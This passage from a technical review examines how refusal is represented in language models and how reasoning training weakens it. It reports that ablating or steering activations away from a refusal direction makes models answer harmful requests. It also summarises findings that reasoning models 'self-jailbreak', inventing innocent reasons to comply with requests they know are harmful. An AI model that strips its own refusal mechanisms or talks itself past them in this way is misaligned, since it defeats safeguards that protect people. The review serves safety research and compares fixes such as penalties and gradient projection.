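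Fixing the chain of thought reduced the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.230 to 0.118 for the Qwen-7B version. For Qwen3-8B it fell from 0.105 to 0.065, and for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.045 to 0.003.

These averages exaggerate the effect where a model nearly always gives the same answer. If one answer in 25 complies fully and the rest refuse, the overall standard deviation is 0.196, while the standard deviation within groups of five averages 0.08. That is a 59 per cent reduction, but one compliant answer is no evidence that the chain of thought mattered. Individual requests give better evidence. For a request to teach identity theft, two of the Llama-8B model's five chains of thought led to full compliance in all ten answers sampled from each, and the other three led to refusal every time.

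For some requests, whether the model complied depended on the first sentence of its chain of thought. The Llama-8B model's compliance score was 0.00 when its chain of thought began with "someone is asking me" how to commit identity theft, but 0.98 when it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do so. The same openings had similar effects on the Qwen-7B model, which had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision to comply or refuse usually formed more gradually.

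The two openings suggest a problem with the chain-of-thought direction. The model considers another person's request in the first and starts solving a problem in the second. A direction computed by contrasting refusals with compliant answers could therefore partly capture the difference between judging a request and working on a task. Removing it might then make the model worse at mathematics even if the decision to refuse depended on a separate direction.

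Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the activations from that of the written reasoning. They used 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refused. They steered the model by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction from its activations, rather than ablating the direction.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
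|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Away from refusal | Removed | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Written anew during steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

With the original chain of thought kept, steering reversed only 39 per cent of refusals. The model had already written reasons to refuse, and these were still available when it wrote the answer. Removing the chain of thought raised the figure to 70 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought actively counteracts steering. However, they did not report a run with the chain of thought removed and no steering, so some of the increase may come from the removal alone.

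Activations and text also appear to reinforce each other. Steering alone reversed 39 refusals and a compliant chain of thought alone reversed 48, for a total of at most 87 different requests. Using both together reversed 94. The margin of seven is small, given that the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 86 per cent of a sample of 50 responses.

The 94 per cent figure shows that intervening on activations can overcome refusal in this model. Ablating the prompt direction had given the same model a compliance score of only 0.29 on the 24 hard requests. The studies used different requests and found their directions from different contrasts, but some of the unreliability that Yamaguchi and colleagues observed may come from the particular directions they used rather than from reasoning models in general.

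Steering is a poor way to measure side effects on reasoning, though, and Yang and colleagues did not try to use it for that. Subtracting the refusal direction shifts every activation by the same amount, even those with no refusal component, which ablation leaves unchanged. Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods on text that Llama-3 8B had generated. Ablation raised the model's prediction loss from 0.195 to 0.213, while subtraction raised it to 0.441.

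### One refusal direction or several

If refusal uses several directions, removing one tests only part of it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal in three chat models. Some cover harmful requests, some cover requests that are incomplete, impossible to answer or beyond the model's abilities, and one covers harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between the categories' directions ranges from −0.06 to 0.92 and is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for refusing hate speech and refusing help with crimes are the most similar. A similarity of 0.4 is about 30 times the average magnitude for random directions in the model's activation space, so the categories have much in common.

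Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of 32 prompts in one category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more, and the paper concludes that they all work as a single control over whether a model refuses, while also affecting how it phrases the refusal. That conclusion rests mainly on experiments with strong steering, which made Gemma refuse almost everything. At a weaker setting, the direction for incomplete requests made Gemma refuse 47 per cent of harmless prompts, while the direction for help with crimes made it refuse all of them.

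Removing a direction derived from safety refusals almost eliminated refusals of hate speech and crime requests in all three models, but left up to half of the refusals in some non-safety categories. Removing a direction derived from a single category often did little to reduce refusals in the others. In Gemma, no single-category direction reversed more than 14 per cent of refusals in a mixed test.

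The paper's summary reports that a direction built from all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87 per cent of refusals, and takes this as evidence of a shared core. For Qwen-7B, however, the detailed results attribute the 87 per cent to a direction built from a single dataset. Directions built from all the categories reversed 35 per cent of that model's refusals on average, and between 17 and 64 per cent depending on which prompts were used. When an ablation fails to remove refusal, the choice of prompts may therefore be the only reason.

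Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, matched their prompts more closely. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt asked about something fictional or unverifiable, one asked for something harmful, and the other two were answerable versions of these. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak cosine similarity of between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested. This is higher than most of the comparable figures for Gemma in the 11-category study, perhaps because differences in topic made the directions in that study less similar. Reporting the peak also favours a high number, because it comes from the layer where the two directions were most similar.

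A classifier trained to detect safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63 per cent accuracy, not far above chance. The two kinds of refusal differed most in the last few layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model first determines that it will refuse, then whether the reason is ignorance or a rule.

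Removing a safety-refusal direction might therefore also weaken a model's ability to detect when it lacks the information to answer, which would fit the drop in TruthfulQA scores. The removal might also affect long reasoning if a model uses the same signal to flag uncertain intermediate results, but none of these studies tested that.

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned three chat models on both kinds of refusal, and the order of training made a large difference. Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 65.5 to 66.6 per cent when it learned knowledge refusals first, but fell to 35.3 when it learned safety refusals first. The gap between the two orders was 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6 for Gemma-2-9B. Both orders used the same data, so a model can learn both kinds of refusal without a large loss in mathematics. The Llama model that learned safety refusals first also refused 75 per cent of the safe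 prompts in XSTest, so part of its drop on GSM8K may come from refusing harmless questions.

### Shared directions and bad estimates

A bad estimate of the refusal direction can harm reasoning even if the true direction has nothing to do with it. Suppose the estimate is off by an angle $\varphi$, and the error points towards $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$, a direction that reasoning uses and that is orthogonal to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$:

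$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{est}} = \cos\varphi\;\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \sin\varphi\;\hat{\mathbf{e}}.$$

If a harmful request's activation lies entirely along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and a mathematics problem's activation lies entirely along $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$, ablating the estimate reduces the request's refusal component by a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$ and the problem's reasoning component by $\sin^2\varphi$. When the estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, ablation removes 90 per cent of the refusal component and 10 per cent of the reasoning component. At a cosine of 0.8, it removes 64 and 36 per cent.

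A worse estimate of the refusal direction therefore removes less refusal and does more damage to reasoning. Reasoning models differed from chat models in both of these ways, so bad estimates could explain the difference even if the true directions don't overlap.

Having too few prompts would not alone cause errors this large. If two estimates have independent errors, the cosine between them is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. A cosine of 0.95 between samples therefore implies that $\sin^2\varphi$ is about 5 per cent, and random errors would rarely point towards reasoning anyway. Bias is a greater concern. If the chain-of-thought direction partly reflects whether the model has started solving a problem, every sample will contain the same error, so the estimates will agree with each other and more data will not correct them. Matched prompts like those Son and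 colleagues wrote would help, but the chains of thought would have to match as well.

A random direction would be a weak control for the same reason that random neurons were. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it should do almost nothing. A fairer control would be a direction for an unrelated property, such as the language of the prompt, along which activations vary as much as they do along the refusal direction while the model solves mathematics problems. If removing that direction reduced reasoning ability as much as removing the refusal direction did, the loss would not be specific to refusal.

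A loss in reasoning that survived these checks could still occur because refusal and reasoning share representations that help both, rather than compete for them. GPT-OSS-20B learned to refuse by reasoning about written policies, so removing the representations it uses for that reasoning should also make it worse at other problems. If so, models that refuse by reasoning should lose more ability than models that refuse without it. Four models are too few to test this, especially as GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the others in size and design.

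Ablating a direction, like ablating neurons, cannot show whether refusal and reasoning compete or whether reasoning benefits from the same signal as refusal. Shifting the model's activations slightly towards and away from refusal while it solves mathematics problems would be more informative. If the two compete, a small shift towards refusal should lower the score and a small shift away should raise it. If reasoning benefits from the signal, these effects should be reversed.

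## The angle between the reasoning and safety directions

If refusal and reasoning compete as directions, they should point partly in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues measured the angle between them in the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained both models on reasoning data, measured how far the activations moved, and designed a penalty to keep the models safe.

### Building the two directions

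For the safety direction, they took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and paired each one with two replies, a fixed two-sentence refusal and the compliant reply that AdvBench supplies. They ran both versions through the model and computed the difference-in-means from the activations at the last token. Using the same refusal every time keeps variation in style out of the average, but the direction may then capture that wording better than refusal in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that different kinds of refusal have noticeably different directions.

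The reasoning direction separates correct from incorrect solutions to about 2,200 problems in mathematics and science. The correct solutions came from official answers and expert explanations, and the incorrect ones were the model's own failed attempts. Zhu's group computed one direction for each of four benchmarks and averaged them.

This contrast confounds correctness with authorship, since an official solution differs from a small model's attempt in length and style even when the attempt is right. It may also confound correctness with question difficulty. The 3B model's GPQA sample has 133 correct and 315 incorrect solutions, which total 448, the number of questions in the test. If each question supplied only one solution, the correct ones probably came from questions that were easier for the model. Comparing the model's own correct and incorrect attempts at the same questions would avoid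 both confounds. Even then, a direction that separates good solutions from bad ones might not be the direction in which activations move when a model learns to reason better.

### Whitening and the size of the overlap

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) explains that ordinary cosine similarity gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary most, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.6. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are orthogonal, so the 0.6 came entirely from the larger spread along the first axis.

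Whitening does the same in thousands of dimensions. With $\hat{R}$ for the reasoning direction, $\hat{S}$ for the safety direction and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine is

$$\cos_w(\hat{R},\hat{S}) = \frac{\hat{R}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat{S}}{\sqrt{(\hat{R}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat{R})(\hat{S}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat{S})}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues found that the cosine between the reasoning and safety directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the 3B model and from layer 4 onwards in the 7B model, counting layers from zero. In the layers they later chose for their penalty, it averaged −0.13 in both models. A unit step along the reasoning direction in whitened coordinates therefore moves the activation an average of 0.13 units away from refusal in those layers.

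An absolute cosine of 0.13 is about seven times the chance level of 0.018 for 2,048 dimensions, but the overlap is still small, because the two directions share only $0.13^2 \approx 1.7$ per cent of their squared length. Vectors in a real network can come very close to chance. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports a mean absolute cosine of 0.012 between neurons' output vectors and the refusal direction in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, compared with 0.011 for random vectors.

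Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes defining the tax rate as this squared overlap. In Young's linear theory, training can move the activations only a limited distance. If it must not move them along a capability direction that has cosine $c$ with the safety direction, it can still achieve a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the largest possible safety gain. For $c = -0.13$, that is 99 per cent. This figure is only a guide, because Young defines capability directions by gradients rather than averages, but an overlap this small gives little reason to expect a large safety tax.

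Young also predicts that overlap caused by a lack of room will shrink as models get wider, while overlap inherent in the tasks will not. The average overlap was almost the same at 3,584 dimensions (0.127) as at 2,048 (0.130). This is weak evidence against a lack of room as the cause, since it comes from only two models.

In the last eight layers of the 7B model, the cosine runs from −0.31 to −0.75, well below the average of 0.13. At −0.75, Young's formula leaves only about two-thirds of the possible safety gain.

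However, the cosine is +0.47 in the first layer of the 3B model. One layer is hardly enough to compute whether a solution is correct, so this overlap must come from surface features of the texts. Such features could also affect deeper layers, which is a reason to distrust large cosines.

The whitening is also less reliable because the covariance estimate used only 600 prompts. Activations from 600 prompts can vary in at most 599 dimensions, so at least 1,449 of the 3B model's 2,048 dimensions showed no variation. Adding a small constant to the covariance matrix makes it invertible but gives those unmeasured dimensions the most weight. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) treats whitening as a choice of how to measure angles, and this choice can change them substantially. In the two-dimensional example, whitening would turn the orthogonal vectors $(1,1)$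 and $(1,-1)$ into a pair with a cosine of −0.6.

### Training on reasoning data

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned both models with LoRA on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, each with a long chain of thought. The rate of harmful answers to HEx-PHI's 300 harmful requests rose from 10.00 to 20.33 per cent for the 3B model and from 13.33 to 25.33 per cent for the 7B model. The table also includes results for training with their penalty on movement along the safety direction. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. All figures are percentages.

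| Model | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.0 | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B trained | 20.3 | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3B trained with penalty | 10.0 | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B before training | 13.3 | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B trained | 25.3 | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B trained with penalty | 11.3 | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

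The training barely improved reasoning. The 7B model's average over the two AIME competitions fell from 10.4 to 9.2 per cent, and it answered only 11 more GPQA questions correctly. This makes it hard to attribute the loss of safety to better reasoning. Some of the SafetyBench loss may also come from the test's limit of 16 tokens per answer rather than from lost knowledge, because a model that started a chain of thought would run out of tokens before answering.

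The effect did not appear in the other settings. Gemma 3 4B's rate of harmful answers fell from 12.7 to 5.0 per cent after training on the same kind of data, and Ministral 3 3B's fell from 34.0 to 30.7. Both models also got worse at competition mathematics, so neither is a good test of what happens when reasoning improves. Training the 3B Qwen model on MetaMathQA, a set of shorter worked solutions, raised harmful answers by less than three points and lowered its GPQA score.

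Qwen2.5-14B is a better counterexample. Its GPQA score rose from 38.4 per cent to 46.7 in one training run and 44.2 in another, while its rate of harmful answers fell from 7.0 per cent to 6.3 and 4.7, respectively. It improved far more on GPQA than the smaller models did, though its AIME results were mixed.

The 14B model also hardly ever wrote a chain of thought after training, whereas the 3B and 7B models wrote one for 46 and 60 per cent of the harmful requests. About 40 per cent of their responses with a chain of thought were harmful, compared with 2 per cent (3B) and 4 per cent (7B) of those without one. The models may have refused the most blatant requests without writing a chain of thought, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, the smaller models' starting to write a chain of thought before answering would explain the pattern across these three models at least as well as the angle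 does.

### Which layers change

To find where training affected safety in particular, Zhu's group used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a layer arranges the same prompts before and after training. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the layer's activations before and after, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

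where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale, so $1-\text{CKA}$ measures change. They divided the change on 300 harmful prompts by the change on 300 ordinary ones. In layer 23 of the 3B model the two values were 0.181 and 0.080, a ratio of 2.27. The ratio was highest in layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, where it reached 1.50.

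*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) warns that CKA is high even for unrelated random matrices in high dimensions. With 300 prompts and 2,048 dimensions, random noise would score about 0.87. The ratio is less vulnerable to this problem than the raw scores because its numerator and denominator use the same layer and the same number of prompts. A more serious problem is that CKA subtracts the average activation. If training shifted the activations for every harmful prompt away from refusal by the same amount, CKA would not detect the change, even though this is the kind of movement that the penalty later targets.

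### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhu and colleagues also trained two probes (simple classifiers) on each layer's activations. One separated harmful from harmless prompts and was about 98 per cent accurate both before and after reasoning training. The other predicted whether the model would refuse a given harmful request. Before reasoning training, this second probe did better in some layers than always guessing "refuse", but afterwards it did no better in any layer. They conclude that the models still detected harmful prompts but no longer acted on that information.

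The second probe had only a small lead over guessing to lose. The 3B model originally refused about 91 per cent of the requests, and in the layer where the probe first beat the guessing baseline, it scored 92.3 per cent against 91.7. The trained model still refused about four-fifths of the requests, so it was still distinguishing between requests to refuse and requests to answer. The probe reads activations from before the model writes its response. If the chain of thought now determines whether the model refuses, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found in other reasoning models, the decision may not exist yet at that point. In the 14B model, which kept answering directly, the same probe became slightly more accurate after training.

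Other work supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each, and report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal judgement of harm. In a post of the same name, they describe asking models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is less informative than it looks, because the refusal direction might also promote the word "No".

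In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked reasoning models whether a set of harmful requests were safe. The models classified 95 to 99 per cent of the requests as unsafe, yet gave harmful answers to 60 to 95 per cent of them. A model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 per cent on the classification, but the chains of thought also show that the models recognised harm. They often noted that a request was illegal, then invented an innocent reason for it, such as a security professional testing defences. Strengthening the perceived-harmfulness direction after a sentence giving such a reason could restore refusals.

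Reasoning training therefore seems to leave a model's knowledge of harm mostly intact but weaken the link between that knowledge and refusal. A little more training may repair that link. Yong and Bach trained a 7B model on only 50 examples of safety reasoning, after which it refused over 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance. *HARC* (2026) targets the link directly with a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

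### Movement along the safety direction

If the angle explains the loss of safety, reasoning training should move activations away from refusal. For each layer, Zhu and colleagues measured the displacement

$$d_S = (\mathbf{h}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{before}})\cdot\hat{S}$$

on harmful prompts, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and a negative value means movement away from refusal. In the 7B model's layers 15 to 19 it averaged −7.08, as the account predicts.

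The 3B model does not fit this pattern. In layers 20 to 26 the average shift was −0.013, as some layers moved slightly towards refusal and others slightly away. Layers 27 to 31 moved clearly towards refusal, by between 2.1 and 3.2 units, even though the model gave twice as many harmful answers.

They also compared displacement with the change in harmfulness for individual prompts, using only the prompts whose harmfulness rating had changed, about a third of the total. The rank correlation was 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. They interpreted this to mean that harmfulness increased more when activations moved further from refusal. But movement away from refusal is negative and greater harm is a higher rating, so their interpretation requires a negative correlation, unless they subtracted the ratings in the opposite order.

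### Penalising the movement

Their remedy, the Safety-Direction Penalty, adds the squared displacement to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$, averaged over a chosen set of layers $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_{S,\ell}^{\,2}.$$

Activations can still move in every direction orthogonal to $\hat{S}$. The training computes the penalty only on reasoning examples, by running each one through the model with and without the LoRA addition, so it needs no safety examples beyond those that define the direction. A constraint learned on mathematics might not hold for harmful requests, because the same weight change affects the activations of different inputs differently. It did hold in the 7B model, where the displacement on harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in the penalised layers.

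The penalty brought the rate of harmful answers back to 10.0 per cent for the 3B model and 11.3 per cent for the 7B model. The 7B model averaged 12.3 per cent on AIME, higher than both the original model and the model trained without the penalty. The 3B model kept about a third of its small AIME gain. Both models scored lower on GPQA than they had at the start.

For the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 removed the displacement there but left harmful answers at 18.7 per cent. Zhu and colleagues concluded that later layers were compensating, and extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. They saw the clearest compensation when they penalised only layers 20 and 21, which made the average displacement in the next five layers 2.8 times as large.

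However, the rate of harmful answers did not closely track how far activations moved away from refusal in these runs. The two-layer penalty left activations further from refusal than the seven-layer penalty did, but the model gave fewer harmful answers (14.3 per cent). In the 7B model, the penalty restored safety even though activations in the last three layers still moved about 104 units away from refusal, as far as without the penalty. Those layers have the largest overlaps in the study, with cosines of around −0.7, so these overlaps seem to matter little for whether the model refuses.

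The strength of the penalty, $\gamma$, also had an erratic effect. The 3B model's rate of harmful answers was 7.7% at $\gamma = 0.01$, 10.3% at 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5, 9.3% at 1 and 13.3% at 5. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Neither model went back to refusing the way a developer would want a reasoning model to. Of the 3B model's 270 responses that counted as refusals, 181 were repetitive loops, and 56 of those loops contained some harmful material. The 7B model mostly stopped thinking about harmful requests, writing a chain of thought for 18 per cent of them instead of 60 per cent. When it did think, its answers were harmful as often as before. Applying the old rates of harm to the new mix of responses with and without a chain of thought predicts 10.5 per cent harmful answers, close to the actual 11.3 per cent, so thinking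 less often explains nearly all of the improvement.

### Stronger evidence from an earlier penalty

The Qwen models gained little in reasoning, so they are a weak test of whether a penalty can preserve such gains. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty in runs with larger gains. They trained three chat models on about 6,700 chains of thought and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, and penalised changes in each activation's component along the refusal direction. The runs with the penalty also included 1,000 safety examples. The reasoning score is accuracy on 500 held-out problems, and attack success is the percentage of harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, that the models did not refuse.

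| Model | Reasoning before | Trained | With penalty | Attack success before | Trained | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.6 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 6.1 | 61.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 5.7 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.4 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 18.9 | 69.1 | 17.6 |

Llama-2-7B gained 25 points in reasoning and stayed far safer than after ordinary training. The safety examples alone cannot explain this, because attack success was still 35.3 per cent when they were added without the penalty. With the penalty but no safety examples, attack success was 20.5 per cent and the reasoning score was 66.4. A model can therefore keep most of its safety and all of its reasoning gain, at least on problems like those it trained on.

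Holding the refusal direction in place can still interfere with learning. When Du and colleagues applied a strong penalty throughout training, safety improved further but the models learned less reasoning. The group avoided this loss by applying the penalty only at the start, when the refusal direction drifts fastest. *RefusalGuard* (2026) applies a soft constraint to several refusal directions, which should protect kinds of refusal that a single direction misses but leaves fewer directions free for learning the new task.

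## Gradient conflict and gradient projection

Du and colleagues' penalty limits how far activations can move along one direction. Gradient projection instead removes the part of the training step that would make reasoning worse, so experiments with it also test whether gradient conflict causes the safety tax.

### One step of refusal training

The first-order formula for gradient conflict comes from Taylor's theorem, which also supplies the next term. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the reasoning loss, which describes how that loss curves. A step of size $\eta$ against the refusal gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ then changes the reasoning loss, whose gradient is $g_{\text{reas}}$, by about

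$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{reas}}, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{ref}}^{\top} H g_{\text{ref}}.$$

When $\eta$ is small enough, the first term outweighs the second, the curvature term.

Projection looks for the vector closest to $g_{\text{ref}}$ whose inner product with $g_{\text{reas}}$ is not negative. If there is no conflict, that vector is $g_{\text{ref}}$ itself. Otherwise it lies where the inner product is exactly zero, and the shortest way there is along $g_{\text{reas}}$. Writing it as $g_{\text{ref}} + \lambda g_{\text{reas}}$ and setting the inner product to zero gives $\lambda = -\langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{reas}}\rangle / \lVert g_{\text{reas}}\rVert^2$, so

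$$\tilde g_{\text{ref}} = g_{\text{ref}} - \frac{\langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{reas}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{reas}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{reas}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the reasoning gradient is $(0,1)$ and the refusal gradient is $(3,-1)$. Their inner product is −1, so the formula adds $(0,1)$ to the refusal gradient, which gives $(3,0)$. The squared length falls from 10 to 9, so the refusal loss now falls by $9\eta$ per step instead of $10\eta$. The reasoning loss stays the same to first order.

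In general, the surviving share is $1-\cos^2$, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients (here −0.32). It reaches zero only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Otherwise, some small step improves refusal without making reasoning worse, so a negative inner product is weak evidence of a real trade-off. If refusal and reasoning competed for limited capacity, the cosine should approach −1 late in training, when no small step could improve one skill without hurting the other.

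### Correcting only the steps that conflict

Yichen Sun and colleagues use this formula in SAVeR², their reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models. At each step they compute one gradient from harmful prompts and another from problems in mathematics, code and other subjects. They project the first if the two conflict, then add a multiple of the second, so the model also keeps training on reasoning. (Their pseudocode leaves out this addition.)

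Projection would remove much of the refusal gradient if the conflict were severe, so the method also selects which reasoning problems to use. It keeps the candidates whose gradients conflict least with the refusal gradient. This preserves safety training but weakens the protection for reasoning. Suppose the refusal gradient is $(3,-1)$ and two candidate problems have gradients $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The method keeps the problem with gradient $(1,0)$, which agrees with the refusal gradient, and drops the other. It then applies the refusal step without correction, which makes the model worse at the dropped problem.

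The table gives percentage scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with parts of the method removed. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and BSA measures both whether the chain of thought identifies the risk and whether the answer is safe. LiveCodeBench has 166 programming problems.

| Version | StrongReject | BSA | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 50.2 | 31.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
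| Without reasoning data | 98.3 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| Without projection | 98.9 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Full method | 99.6 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |

Projection removed the whole loss in mathematics, which was only 2.2 points. In code, it recovered just two of the twelve problems lost. The model solved 66 programming problems before safety training, 54 after training without projection and 56 after training with it. Its overall reasoning average changed little despite the loss in code, because its scores on the other tests rose slightly.

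The BSA score also rose by nine points with projection. To first order, projection can only slow down safety training, so the theory does not predict this improvement. Better reasoning may have helped the model identify risks, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

### Removing whole directions

OGPSA, a method from Guanglong Sun and colleagues, a different group, computes reference gradients from small sets of general examples, 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. It then removes from the refusal gradient everything that lies in the span of those reference gradients. If the columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors that cover the same span, the new gradient is

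$$\tilde g_{\text{ref}} = g_{\text{ref}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{ref}}.$$

Unlike SAVeR², OGPSA ignores the sign of the inner product. If the reference gradient is $(0,1)$ and the refusal gradient is $(3,1)$, a refusal step would improve both refusal and the general skill. SAVeR² would leave the refusal gradient unchanged, whereas OGPSA would reduce it to $(3,0)$ and lose the benefit to the general skill.

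They tested the method on two chat models, using 10,000 safety examples. The table shows results for supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The WildChat column gives the percentage of toxic requests refused. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
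|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 44.83 | 16.00 | 3.33 | 34.18 | 73.50 | 64.33 |
| Without projection | 95.53 | 65.80 | 0.53 | 30.98 | 72.14 | 51.94 |
| With OGPSA | 97.14 | 63.60 | 3.03 | 31.31 | 70.64 | 63.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before | 56.59 | 15.80 | 1.90 | 22.90 | 71.07 | 67.28 |
| Without projection | 99.87 | 59.40 | 0.28 | 26.94 | 69.00 | 43.25 |
| With OGPSA | 94.48 | 45.80 | 3.28 | 27.95 | 70.00 | 57.67 |

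The study's headline figure is an average gain over ten benchmarks, which OGPSA raised from 33.98 to 42.74 per cent for Qwen and from 19.74 to 32.98 per cent for Llama. This figure is a poor measure of reasoning because it averages relative changes, which gives the most weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of Qwen's 8.8 extra points, although Qwen's score on it rose only from 0.53 to 3.03 per cent. For Llama, SimpleQA accounts for more than the entire increase.

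Projection most clearly helped with instruction following, where Qwen recovered almost all of a 12-point loss and Llama recovered 14 of 24 points. But it also made Llama less safe, lowering its refusal rate on toxic requests by 14 points. On GPQA, the hardest reasoning test here, projection changed each model's score by about a point or less.

Mathematics scores also changed little. After supervised fine-tuning, OGPSA raised Qwen's GSM8K score from 89.61 to 90.83 per cent and its scores on two AIME competitions by 0.4 points each. When the reference examples came from GSM8K instead, the two AIME scores rose by 2.2 and 1.6 points. These larger gains are consistent with the projection protecting whichever skill the reference examples measure.

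The same run fits less well with the idea that the projection protects separate skills, because mathematical reference examples also raised the SimpleQA score from 0.79 to 3.44 per cent. Truthfulness examples alone raised it to 3.70 per cent, but helpfulness examples alone raised it only to 1.16 per cent. School mathematics contains almost none of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection may have protected a more general habit, such as giving a definite answer instead of declining.

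Over the full run, OGPSA removes only about 50 directions from a space of more than seven billion dimensions, counting every update of the reference gradients. Removing so few directions would barely change a random gradient, so if OGPSA's benefits are real, the refusal gradients must overlap with the reference gradients far more than a random gradient would. However, the study reports no error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

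### Leaving ordinary activations unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect activations and never compute a reasoning gradient. Their method, NSPO, runs 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model. For each weight matrix $W$, the inputs it receives form the columns of a matrix $K$, and its outputs are $WK$. Any change $\Delta$ to the weights that satisfies $\Delta K = 0$ leaves those outputs the same:

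$$(W+\Delta)K = WK.$$

To find such changes, they compute the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ and keep those with eigenvalues near zero, which are the input directions that ordinary text hardly uses. They then project each gradient onto these directions, which confines training to them.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and ordinary text always produces inputs that are multiples of $(1,1)$. The unused direction is $(1,-1)$. Projecting a gradient of $(3,1)$ onto this direction gives $(1,-1)$, which has only 20 per cent of the original squared length. The resulting weight change has no effect on the output for the ordinary input $(2,2)$, since $2-2=0$, but it still affects the output for a harmful request with the input $(2,0)$.

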